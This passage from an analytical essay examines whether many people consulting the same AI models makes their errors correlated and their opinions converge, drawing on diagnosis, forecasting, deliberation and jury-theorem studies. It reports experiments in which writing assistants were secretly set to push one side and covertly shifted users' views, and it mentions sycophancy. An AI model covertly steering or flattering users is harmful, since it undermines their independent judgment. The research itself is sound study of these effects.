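The trainees also avoided many of the AI's mistakes. Those who had it only during diagnosis were right 67% of the time on scans it got wrong and 77% of the time on scans it got right. That ten-point difference adds less than 0.01 to the correlation between two trainees' errors. The same calculation gives about 0.03 for the group that had the AI at both stages, because they accepted more of its correct answers but about as many of its wrong ones. Both figures are too small to matter to a committee of three, but a correlation of 0.03 would matter in a vote among hundreds of people.

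In both experiments, committees of trainees who had AI help only in the workshop fell further short of the benchmark mentioned earlier. He and colleagues suggest that AI help during training leads people to approach cases more uniformly, while AI help on real cases lets each trainee compare the AI's assessment with her own. They didn't observe how the trainees reasoned, so this explanation is untested.

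In the second experiment, people didn't have the AI for the scans on which accuracy was measured. The result, 93.2% against a benchmark of 95.8%, therefore shows what they had learned from working with an AI, not what happens when people consult the same AI about the same case. The first experiment does show that, but it used only 30 scans, and the AI got five of them wrong. A different five mistakes might have been harder to spot.

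The statistical tests make the differences between committees look more certain than they are. The researchers compared 5,000 simulated draws of committees per group and reported that every difference was significant. But each draw reused the same trainees and scans, so more draws add no information about other scans. In the second experiment, getting one more scan right raises a committee's accuracy by 6.7 percentage points.

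The committees, like the groups in the image study, never met, and they had only three members. Small groups can gain the most from better individual judgment, as the earlier example of ten advice-takers showed. We would need to know how many trainees were wrong on each scan to tell whether a vote among all 84 in a group would also have benefited.

### A forecasting site after ChatGPT's release

Spiro looked outside the laboratory for signs that people had absorbed the models' shared errors. He compared Metaculus forecasts on 179 questions before and after ChatGPT's release and found no clear sign of AI influence.

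The study could reliably detect a shift in the crowd's forecast only if it covered at least 6.3% of the distance to the models' answers. If a tenth of the forecasters had consulted an AI and given its answer a weight of 0.3, the average forecast would have moved only 3% of that distance. The site also combines forecasts using a median that gives more weight to recent ones, and Spiro notes that a few people copying an AI may not noticeably change a median.

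The timing limits the result even more. The "before" forecast was the last one recorded before 1 November 2022, and the "after" forecast was the first one recorded after 1 February 2023. ChatGPT came out on 30 November, so for a question with frequent forecasts, the comparison covers only about two months of use. The models whose answers Spiro used, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were 2025-era systems that nobody could have used then. If forecasters had followed the original ChatGPT, and its answers differed from the later models', this method could have missed their reliance on it. The result is very little evidence about forecasters who have used AI for years.

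He found that the correlation between people's biases and the models' fell from 0.87 to −0.28, but most of that drop comes from technology questions. People overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 25 percentage points on the 16 earlier technology questions, the same as the models, and underestimated it by 8 points on the eight later ones. Across the other four topics, the correlation hardly changed, from 0.55 on the earlier questions to 0.41 on the later ones.

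Spiro suggests that forecasters familiar with technology may have recognised the models' overconfidence and corrected for it. But eight questions are too few to show this, and he found that the change in correlation could easily have been chance (p = 0.92). On health questions, people's bias did move toward the models' bias, from −2 points to +17, but there were only six later questions. Neither change is good evidence about the influence of AI.

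### When the AI forecasts better than people

The forecasters on Metaculus had little reason to copy the models that Spiro tested. He compared the forecasters with the models using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The site's combined forecast scored 0.084, and the three models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. On 27% of the questions, the models gave the correct outcome such a high probability that the answer may have been in their training data. Without those questions, the models scored between 0.212 and 0.248, so the worst was hardly better than always answering 50%.

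People have more reason to copy an AI that forecasts better than they do. The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* describes a contest in which AI did forecast better, and combining its predictions with human judgment lowered accuracy. The researcher Csaszar attributes the AI's success to its not having some human limits on time, memory and consistency. A model's success in the tournament also seemed related to its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of graduate-level knowledge. If so, people should have more reason to copy models as they improve. But one tournament about technology ventures doesn't show that AI now forecasts better than people in general, or better than a large crowd of experienced forecasters.

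Csaszar explains that human judgment added "idiosyncratic noise and error" to the AI's predictions. Such errors are a problem when one person adjusts an AI's forecast, but they largely cancel out in a crowd of a thousand. Someone who makes the AI's forecast worse can therefore still be useful in a crowd, provided the crowd doesn't share a large bias.

A better AI makes its users less independent but may make their average more accurate. In the earlier model with 1,000 users, suppose the AI's typical error fell from 6 to 3. Each user's best weight on the AI's answer and the correlation between users' errors would both rise from 0.74 to 0.92. If everyone used the best weight, the crowd's squared error would fall from 19.5 to 7.6. The crowd would still be much less accurate than if nobody had asked the AI, but only because this version of the model assumes that unaided users share no bias.

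### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between the studies probably comes from the errors people shared before they got advice. The medical trainees were beginners who tended to see cancer in harmless scans, and many forecasters misjudged the scale of Bitcoin's hash rate. In both cases, an AI could move the whole group toward the truth. Ordinary people are probably better at recognising what is in a picture than beginners are at reading a chest scan, so the groups in the image study may have had fewer shared errors for the AI to correct and more useful knowledge to lose.

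The effect of an AI's error on the group's answer also depends on the task. When people vote on a label, an AI's mistake may do no harm unless enough of them accept it to decide the result. The trainees rejected most of the AI's mistakes, so those mistakes usually didn't reach a majority. In the forecasting experiment, people couldn't check a figure for the following month the way a trainee could re-examine a scan. The median forecast depended on how many people accepted the assistant's figure and whether it was too high or too low.

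The evidence is still weak because the experiments used few questions. Researchers can measure individual accuracy well by recruiting hundreds of people, but they can learn about shared errors only from questions on which the AI could have misled everyone. The first cancer experiment had five scans that the AI got wrong, and the forecasting experiment had six questions in total. The Metaculus study had many more questions but no record of who had used an AI. It also compared forecasts from before ChatGPT's release with forecasts from soon after, when few people could have been relying on an AI for long.

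## Do views on contested questions converge?

Unlike the questions in the last section's experiments, policy and moral questions usually have no answer key. So far, conversations with AI seem to move people's views on such questions in a common direction without bringing those views closer together.

### Talking to an AI about policy

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) measured both how much people's views changed and how much they differed from one another. In the study, 4,088 Americans rated policy proposals from 0 to 10, talked to one of six AI models, and rated the proposals again. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The 65 proposals concerned taxes and benefits, energy, voting rules, and how chatbots should behave. Three quarters of the participants discussed the policy topic, for ten minutes on average. The rest, a control group, talked to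 the AI about travel.

About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the general political questions and 1.30 on the questions about chatbots. These averages count moves in both directions, so they don't show whether people moved in the same direction.

Hewitt and colleagues looked for a common direction by comparing their results with four earlier *deliberative polls* on the same proposals. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens state their views before and after reading balanced briefing material, discussing the issues in small groups, and questioning competing experts. The more support a proposal had gained in the polls, the more it tended to gain after conversations with the AI. The control group showed no such pattern. This is good evidence of a shared shift, because random movements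 would not have followed the polls.

| | Deliberative polls | Conversations with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Change in standard deviation | −0.13 | +0.11 on general politics, +0.10 on chatbots |
| Change in the gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 (not significant) |

The spread of views narrowed in the polls and widened slightly after the AI conversations. That widening was statistically significant compared with the participants' earlier ratings, but not compared with the control group (p = 0.07). The safest reading is that participants' views moved in the same direction without becoming less spread out.

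These results don't fit the earlier model, in which everyone moves 30% of the way toward the same figure, which would have cut a standard deviation of 3 points to 2.1. Perhaps the models discussed the proposals without giving users a single position to move toward. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may have kept users' views from converging, though they didn't test this. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) gives the idea some support. In its small experiment with 83 people, 59% changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 33% for one that reinforced their opinion and 31% for a balanced one. Only the difference between the disagreeing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant.

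Hewitt and colleagues found no overall difference in how the six models moved people's views. If rival models push people the same way, switching providers wouldn't prevent the shift.

But the study could have missed fairly large differences between models, because only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two models' average effects on a proposal would have a standard error of about 0.3 points. A real difference of half a point could then easily go undetected.

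### Is a shift like a deliberative poll's a good one?

Hewitt and colleagues interpret the resemblance to deliberative polls as a sign that the models' influence is broadly desirable. This standard is appealing because people who disagree about a policy may still agree on a fair way to think it over. If an AI moves opinions in the same direction as that process, there is some reason to believe it is informing people rather than manipulating them. The researchers acknowledge that a poll's organisers must choose what to include in the briefing material, that AI and deliberation may work by different mechanisms, and that an AI could sometimes do better than the poll.

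The resemblance is less informative about independence, because participants in a deliberative poll read the same briefing material and hear each other's arguments. Their errors can correlate too. If the material and the AI models both reflect a mistaken expert consensus, both will move people toward the same mistake.

### Writing assistants with an opinion

An AI can also influence people while they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Participants could accept the suggestions word by word or ignore them.

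Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as people writing alone to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. On average, people with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without using any suggestions and accepted only 11.5% in full.

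Their attitudes changed less than their writing. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. On a numerical scale, the favourable assistant moved attitudes by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19 in the opposite direction.

Shifts of this size can matter when opinion is closely divided. Suppose a population is split 50–50 and its opinions follow a bell curve. Moving everyone by 0.22 standard deviations would change the split to about 59–41 without changing the spread of opinion. If half the population used one assistant and half used the other, the average would barely move and the standard deviation would grow by only about 2%.

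Few people noticed that the assistant was one-sided. Only 10% of those who agreed with its opinion said its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. Most people in both groups didn't think it had influenced their argument.

Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made the assistants strongly opinionated, so the results show what an opinionated assistant could do, not what ordinary assistants do. They also asked participants about their original opinions only after the writing task, when the assistant might already have influenced the answers.

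A later study by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others avoided that problem. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total. In the first, an AI assistant suggested text favouring standardised testing in schools. On a five-point scale, people who used it ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% who hadn't accepted any of its suggested words. Reading the same arguments in a list had a weaker effect.

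In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who used the assistant moved toward its side, while the control group's didn't. Warning people about the bias beforehand or explaining it afterwards made no difference.

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* warns that a biased model used by many people could sway an entire population's position on a policy. That could happen if the effect lasts and the model leans the same way for everybody. But the experiments measured attitudes soon after a single essay, and it isn't known whether the effect fades or builds up with repeated use.

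### When opinions only look more alike

Even an assistant with no instructions to take a side can change how people's opinions appear to others. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 people in the UK wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote a version based on each person's rating, notes or full paragraph, which participants could edit until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of the AI versions and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time.

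A separate group of 10,017 readers judged the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. With AI help, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident, on a 100-point scale. They also seemed more alike on 22 of the 29 attributes rated. For example, the standard deviation of perceived confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5, mainly because the AI made unconfident writers sound much more confident and hardly changed the others. All three models changed readers' impressions in much the same way.

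Röttger and colleagues measured what readers thought of the writers, not what the writers believed. Someone judging public opinion from these paragraphs would think people held their views more firmly than they do. A population that uses AI could therefore look more settled on a question even if nobody had changed their mind.

### Moral judgments

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) gave 1,269 people advice on a well-known dilemma in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people and the only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. Each person read advice either for or against pushing him. The researchers took the advice from ChatGPT's answers but told some people it came from a "moral advisor". Half the versions included reasons, and the others gave only the recommendation.

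| Source named | Reasons given | Approved of pushing after advice to push | Approved of pushing after advice not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

It made no significant difference whether the advice came with reasons or which source it was attributed to. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcomed any advice that relieved them of a hard choice.

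Since there were only two possible answers, these percentages describe the whole distribution. In the first row, two people who had read the same advice gave the same answer about 59% of the time, on average, compared with 41% for two people who had read opposite advice. The advice therefore made people's answers depend on each other, even though nobody can score them as right or wrong.

The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show whether advice made people's views more alike. If, without advice, 30% of people would have approved of pushing the stranger, being told to push him raised approval to 70%. That would reverse the majority but leave the chance that two randomly chosen people disagree at 42%.

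The real ChatGPT of December 2022 gave inconsistent advice on this question, so it wouldn't have moved all its users toward the same answer. Krügel and colleagues report that later versions identify the dilemma and don't take a side.

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, compared an AI's influence with that of a group. Their 165 participants in Russia judged 18 dilemmas, and most heard answers from six actors on a video call or from a supposed AI that played recorded messages. The AI influenced people about as much as the actors when it gave reasons, and less when it gave only an answer. This conflicts with Krügel's result, but it's hard to know how much weight to give the new finding. According to the paper, the reference answers came from the control group, and the actors and the AI contradicted them. Yet the paper counts answers close to the reference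 as conformity, when one would expect them to show resistance.

Changes in moral views can also last at least two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale and then discuss some of them with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for leniency on acts rated above the midpoint and for strictness on acts rated below it. Among the 26 people who heard arguments for strictness and returned two weeks later, average ratings of those acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the conversation and were 4.7 at the follow-up. Arguments for leniency lowered ratings from about 7.5 to 7.0, and the ratings were 6.8 two weeks later.

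People tend to give less extreme ratings anyway when they rate something a second time, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation. Their chatbot could push two people in opposite directions about the same act, so the study doesn't show what happens when everyone hears the same opinion.

Experiments that compare the full range of moral views with and without a shared AI adviser are hard to find. The trolley experiment comes closest, but it had no group without AI advice. These studies also concern what people should do in particular situations, not more abstract questions such as whether people have free will.

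### When an AI learns from its users

An AI's opinions may come partly from the people it advises, because companies train new models on people's writing and their reactions to earlier models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that this feedback could eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs.

In their mathematical model, n users each keep collecting evidence about the same quantity. The AI combines their beliefs and reports the result to everyone. Let λ₁ be how much the AI trusts each user and λ₂ how much each user trusts the AI, where 1 means as much as they trust themselves. The population settles on a false belief when

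n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

People who share an AI count the same evidence more than once. One user's evidence reaches the AI, which passes it on to all the users, including her. She treats the AI's report as new evidence, although it partly repeats her own. Each round trip multiplies the total weight of old evidence by n × λ₁ × λ₂, where n is the number of users and λ₁ and λ₂ are the levels of trust in each direction between users and the AI. With 100 users and trust of 0.05 in both directions, the multiplier is 0.25, so the repeated evidence fades and people approach the truth. With trust of 0.2, the multiplier is 4, and the weight of old evidence soon grows so large that new observations can't correct an early mistake.

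Having millions of users does not guarantee that the condition holds. Qiu and colleagues point out that trust in each person's opinion tends to shrink as the group grows. They also note that people check facts and that models can learn from sources other than their users, which could prevent lock-in.

They then simulated the process with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. Each copy played a person with an opinion taken from a Reddit debate and repeatedly consulted an adviser that could see everyone's opinions. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. In a debate about whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier, opinions began in two opposing camps and were nearly uniform after 200 rounds.

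The simulation shows that the process can occur, but the same model played both the adviser and the people, and the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the adviser. Real people may be more stubborn, and they also talk to each other and learn from events.

### What chat logs can show

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of feedback in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that people had with ChatGPT through another website over a year. They used a language model to extract concepts from the conversations and arranged these concepts in a tree, with related ones on nearby branches. Their diversity score is higher when the concepts in users' messages lie further apart on the tree. The main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

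Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. After each of three model updates, the trend turned downward on the main measure. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for other differences, all six diversity measures showed a decline after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The decline on the main measure was just short of significance (p = 0.07).

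Even a clear fall in diversity wouldn't show that users' beliefs had converged, because the study measured which concepts came up in their messages. Someone who asks for arguments against the death penalty may support it, oppose it or need the arguments for an assignment. The diversity of concepts could fall because people started using ChatGPT for fewer purposes, even if they disagreed as much as before. It could also stay the same while their views converged.

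The timings also don't establish that feedback was the cause. An update can change a model's style, abilities and refusals at once, and any of these could affect what people ask next. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and recommend experiments that randomly change what a chatbot shows its users.

### Ideas, arguments and reasoning

The evidence that AI makes people's output more alike is stronger for creative ideas, but it is also mixed. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that story ideas from an AI improved individual writers' stories but made the stories more similar. Meincke and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT reduced the variety of ideas in brainstorming. Ashkinaze and colleagues, however, found that exposure to AI ideas made a population's ideas more diverse. An AI's suggestions may replace the ideas people would have had themselves or add new ones.

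An AI can also bring new arguments into a conversation between people. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), groups of four or five people discussed the use of AI in healthcare for ten minutes. In some groups, a bot introduced arguments that nobody had raised, and those groups covered a wider range than the others.

Results about ideas don't carry over to conclusions, because variety doesn't have the same value in both. A brainstorming group wants many different ideas, since an unusual one may turn out to be the best, but a factual question has only one right answer. Varied ideas also don't guarantee varied conclusions, since people who hear a dozen new arguments may all end up on the same side. Similar ideas don't guarantee agreement either, and people who write very similar stories may still vote differently.

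Sourati and colleagues make a broader claim in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in March 2026. They argue that people's reasoning, as well as their expression, is becoming more uniform as they rely on the same models. The findings on writing fit their claim about expression. As earlier sections described, Röttger's readers found AI-assisted writers more alike, and models often repeat the same ideas and proofs.

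The part of the claim about people's reasoning has much less support. The spread of opinions didn't fall in *DeliberationBench*, and the evidence from the chat logs is mixed. But those studies didn't measure reasoning, so they don't refute the claim either. Two people can reason the same way and still disagree about a tax because one cares more about equality and the other about growth. If that way of reasoning leads them both to overlook an effect of the tax, their disagreement will hide the shared mistake.

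## What is a majority among users of one model worth as evidence?

When a large crowd uses the same model, the majority's view may be no better evidence than a single answer from the model. An observer can learn much more from the size of the majority, but only if she knows how many people adopted the model's answer instead of judging for themselves.

### A vote with a shared adviser

Suppose people answering yes-or-no questions are right 60% of the time on their own, and an AI is right 80% of the time. On each question, each person has a 30% chance of adopting the AI's answer (a follow rate of 0.3) and otherwise uses her own judgment. People's own errors are unrelated to each other and to the AI's errors.

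When the AI is right, a user is right with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72%. When it is wrong, only users who ignore it can be right, which lowers the probability to 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. Overall, each user is right 66% of the time, compared with 60% alone.

The majority vote, however, is less accurate with the AI. A majority of 101 people is right about 98% of the time without it and about 81% of the time with it, although a majority of 101 independent people who were each right 66% of the time would almost always be right.

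| Follow rate | One user | Majority of 3 | Majority of 101 | Very large majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 65% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 62% | 68% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 20% | 64% | 70% | 87% | 80% |
| 30% | 66% | 72% | 81% | 80% |
| 50% | 70% | 76% | 80% | 80% |

At a follow rate of 20% or more, the majority of a very large crowd is right only when the AI is, so the vote is evidence only of what the AI said.

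### One follower in six

The crowd can outvote an AI error only if more than half its members are right when the AI is wrong. With a follow rate of r, that means

(1 − r) × 0.6 > 0.5

so r must be below one sixth. The AI's accuracy doesn't appear in the condition. It determines how often the crowd faces an AI error, but not whether the crowd can overcome one.

This kind of model comes from research on "opinion leaders", whom voters sometimes copy. Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*, introduced the standard version, in which the leader is only as accurate as the voters. Copying such a leader doesn't help any individual, but it can still spoil the vote. Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024), in *To Lead or to be Led*, allow the leader and the voters to differ in accuracy. In their version, a large enough crowd almost always finds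 the right answer if the follow rate is below

Δp / (Δp + 1)

where Δp is how much more likely people are to choose the right answer than a wrong one when they judge for themselves. Here Δp is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2, which gives one sixth again. For people who are right 75% of the time, the limit is one third. It never exceeds one half, however competent people are.

A crowd below the limit may still need to be very large to outvote an AI error. For a 95% chance of doing so, it needs about 65 people if nobody follows the AI and about 420 if 10% do.

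*Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) describes a related paradox, in which the jury theorem can fail if a leader's opinions are reliable. In the model here, a better AI can cause failure indirectly, because it gives each user more reason to follow it, and a higher follow rate can take the crowd past the limit. Using several AIs doesn't necessarily help. Karge and colleagues point out that several leaders who always err together have the same effect as one.

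### What the size of the majority reveals

The margin of a vote is evidence of whether the majority is right, even when the voters share no sources. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the example of 14 independent AI advisers, each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time on average, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8–6.

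Among users of one AI, the size of a majority can help indicate whether the AI's answer is correct. Suppose an observer knows that the AI said yes, and that yes and no were equally likely to be correct beforehand. Suppose also that 30% of users adopt the AI's answer, while the rest decide on their own and are right 60% of the time. Then 72% of all users should say yes if the AI is right, and 58% if it is wrong. Most users say yes in both cases, but the majority is larger when yes is correct.

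In a very large crowd, an observer who knows the follow rate can therefore tell whether the AI is right by checking whether the share is closer to 72% or 58%. The size of the share still reflects the users' own knowledge, but an observer who looks only at which answer won the majority misses it.

With 101 users, chance affects the vote, but the margin is still informative. An observer who accepted the AI's answer only when at least 64 of them agreed with it would be right about 95% of the time, compared with 81% for the majority. At 60 votes to 41, she should reject the majority's answer, because it has only about a 9% chance of being correct. If she wrongly assumed that the voters were independent and each 66% accurate, she would put the odds in its favour at about 300,000 to one.

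All this depends on knowing the follow rate. The table shows, for three follow rates, the chance that "yes" is correct when the AI's answer is "yes".

| Votes for yes, out of 101 | If 10% follow | If 30% follow | If 50% follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 99% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 56% | 0.6% |
| 68 | nearly 100% | 94% | 5% |
| 73 | nearly 100% | 99.7% | 45% |

The same 60 votes can be strong evidence for yes or strong evidence against it, depending on what share of users follow the AI. A larger crowd doesn't solve this problem. If exactly 64% of a million users say yes, 10% of all the users may be following an AI that correctly says yes, or 40% may be following one that wrongly says yes.

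Some results show that the AI is wrong even if we don't know how often people follow it. If people are right 60% of the time alone, a large crowd should never give a correct AI less than 60% support, so a smaller share means the AI is wrong. But this requires knowing how well people would do alone on that particular question. An average from other questions could mislead, since people may do worse on hard questions and follow the AI more.

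### When everyone has the same evidence

The users in this model know something that the AI doesn't. Jurors often have no such private information, because they all hear the same witnesses and see the same exhibits. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) examines what happens to Condorcet's theorem in that case.

The theorem assumes that once we know whether the defendant is guilty, one juror's vote doesn't help predict another's. Dietrich and List explain why this assumption fails. If an observer knows that the defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote to acquit, she should suspect that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too.

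In their model, guilt or innocence affects the evidence, and the evidence affects the votes. A juror is competent if they are more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would. Adding jurors corrects mistakes of interpretation, but it can't correct misleading evidence, such as an innocent person's hair that the wind has blown to the crime scene. As the jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence points to the truth. Even a unanimous verdict from an enormous jury may therefore leave reasonable doubt.

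Suppose the evidence points to the truth 80% of the time, and each juror interprets it correctly 60% of the time. A very large jury will be right 80% of the time, as in the vote among AI users. But about 60% of jurors will vote the way the evidence points whether it is accurate or misleading, so the size of the majority no longer helps an observer tell which it is.

If people know nothing about a subject except what an AI tells them, their agreement can't show whether the AI's answer is right. Their agreement can provide further evidence if they already know the subject well.

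### Are larger crowds at least better?

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) propose a jury theorem for voters with common influences, such as shared evidence, a shared method, and noise or heat in the room. The theorem treats votes as independent only after accounting for all such influences. It concludes that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups".

That creates what Dietrich and Spiekermann call a tension between independence and competence. Once the description of a question includes everything that affects all the voters, there will be some questions they usually get wrong. The theorem therefore requires only a *tendency* to competence. For instance, voters must have a 58% chance of being right on at least as many questions as those on which they have a 42% chance. The same must hold for every other pair of probabilities equally far above and below 50%.

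Users of a shared AI can violate this condition. In the example with a 30% follow rate, each user has a 72% chance of being right on four fifths of questions and a 42% chance on the rest, but never a 58% chance. Larger crowds therefore aren't always better: the majority's accuracy rises to about 83% with 25 people, then declines toward 80%. With 25 people, the majority is already almost always right when the AI is right, so adding more people improves accuracy little on those questions. When the AI is wrong, each user is more likely wrong than right, so adding people makes a correct majority less likely.

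### Estlund's defence of deference

In *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, David Estlund (1994) argues that people can defer to a leader without losing the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires. Voters are independent in this sense if one being right doesn't make another more likely to be right. Two people who always follow an infallible leader are therefore independent, because each is certain to be right whatever the other does.

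Estlund's main example has a leader who is right 80% of the time and two voters who are each right 60% of the time. Each voter agrees with the leader 60% of the time. The two voters are both right 36% of the time, as they would be if they were independent (0.6 × 0.6). Estlund compares them with voters who ignore the leader and are right 55% of the time. If 101 voters could improve from 55% to 60% and remain independent, their majority's accuracy would rise from about 84% to 98%.

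To remain independent, voters must choose well when to agree with the leader. Estlund shows that "blind" deference, in which people agree with the leader on what might as well be a random selection of questions, almost always violates independence. Voters who agree with the leader more than half the time must be right at least as often as they agree with it. The users in the example above fail this test because they agree with the AI 69% of the time but are right only 66% of the time. They adopt the AI's answer only 30% of the time, but their own judgment often matches it.

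People who consult the same AI separately can still make correlated errors. Suppose that, once we know whether the AI is right, knowing one user's answer doesn't help us predict another's. If users are more accurate when the AI is right than when it is wrong, their errors are still correlated, because one user's error suggests that the AI was wrong, which makes errors by other users more likely. Their errors are independent only if they are equally accurate in both cases.

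Estlund's example avoids this because, when the leader is right, one voter's being right makes the other less likely to be right, which exactly offsets the correlation the leader creates. This pattern is unusual, and it can't extend to a large crowd because many people can't all differ from one another on a question with two answers. If every pair of voters behaved like the pair in his example, there could be at most three voters.

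He gives a second example to show that the offset isn't needed, and says its voters are independent whether the leader is right or wrong. His figures don't quite support this. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right half the time, so two independent voters would both be right in 25% of those cases, but in the example they are both right in 23.75%. This small difference again keeps the voters independent overall, and it limits such a crowd to 20 people.

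Estlund leaves open whether such cases are likely in practice, but his argument shows that what matters is whether people can recognise the leader's mistakes. The medical trainees in the cancer-diagnosis study came close to doing so when they had the AI only during diagnosis. They were only ten percentage points less accurate on the scans the AI got wrong, and they were right more often than they agreed with it (about 75% against 70%), so they pass his test. People who adopt an AI's answer because they can't judge the question themselves will usually fail it.

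### Does a follower's agreement count for anything?

Alvin Goldman raises the same issue in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), using the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. Once we know what the guru believes, learning that a follower agrees gives us no more evidence, since she would have agreed whether he was right or wrong. Goldman argues that another believer adds evidence only if she is more likely to accept the guru's claim when it is true than when it is false.

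By this standard, a typical user in the 30% example adds some evidence. When the AI says yes, she also says yes 72% of the time if the AI is right and 58% of the time if it is wrong. An observer who hears only the AI's answer should be 80% confident in it. A user's agreement should raise that confidence to about 83%, compared with about 86% if the person agreeing hadn't consulted the AI.

Disagreement with the AI is stronger evidence than agreement with it. If the AI answers yes and a user answers no, the observer's confidence should fall to about 73%, the same as if the user had never consulted the AI. Users who just follow the AI never contradict it, so anyone who does must have used her own judgment. An observer who knows that many people consulted the same AI should therefore discount their agreement with it but not their disagreement.

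David Coady, in *When Experts Disagree* (2006), replies to Goldman that someone who accepts all of a source's claims may still have chosen the source carefully. If she did, her trust can be evidence that the source is reliable. An AI's popularity may therefore be some evidence of its reliability when an observer knows little about it, though people may also choose an AI because it is free or already on their phone. But if the observer already knows that the AI is right 80% of the time on questions of this kind, its popularity adds little evidence about whether it is right on this one.

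Jennifer Lackey, in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), argues that a person can depend on a source without merely echoing it. That person may assess the source's reliability, watch for errors, and be ready to reject its claims. Many people who check an AI's reasoning before accepting it fit this description. It remains to ask how much evidence each additional check adds.

In the earlier example about flawed arguments, 90% of the AI's arguments are sound, and a reader accepts 98% of those and 80% of the flawed ones. Suppose ten readers check an argument and all accept it. If each reader notices flaws independently of the others, the probability that the argument is sound rises from 90% to about 98.6%. But if they all notice the same fifth of the flaws and miss the rest, the probability stays at about 90%, even though each reader is individually just as accurate.

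Lackey is therefore right that dependent believers can add evidence, and checking an argument adds more than repeating it. But readers with the same training may overlook the same flaws, and then the second reader's approval adds much less than the first's. Goldman's test has to be applied again for each new reader, taking into account that earlier readers accepted the argument.

### Counting one source several times

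People would need to make such adjustments themselves when they hear that others agree. Experiments suggest that many don't, even when they know exactly how their information overlaps. Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*.

In the main experiment in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019), participants estimated how many items were in an imaginary container and earned more money for accurate answers. Four computers, A to D, independently estimated the number. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and three averages, each combining A's estimate with one of the others. Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows A's estimate can work out the others from the averages.

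For example, when the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. The best answer is the average of the original estimates, 7.75. Someone who averages the four numbers she sees gets 9.88, because A's estimate then has a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%. Over many such tasks, this mistake makes the average squared error 75% larger, so the four estimates are worth only about 2.3 independent estimates.

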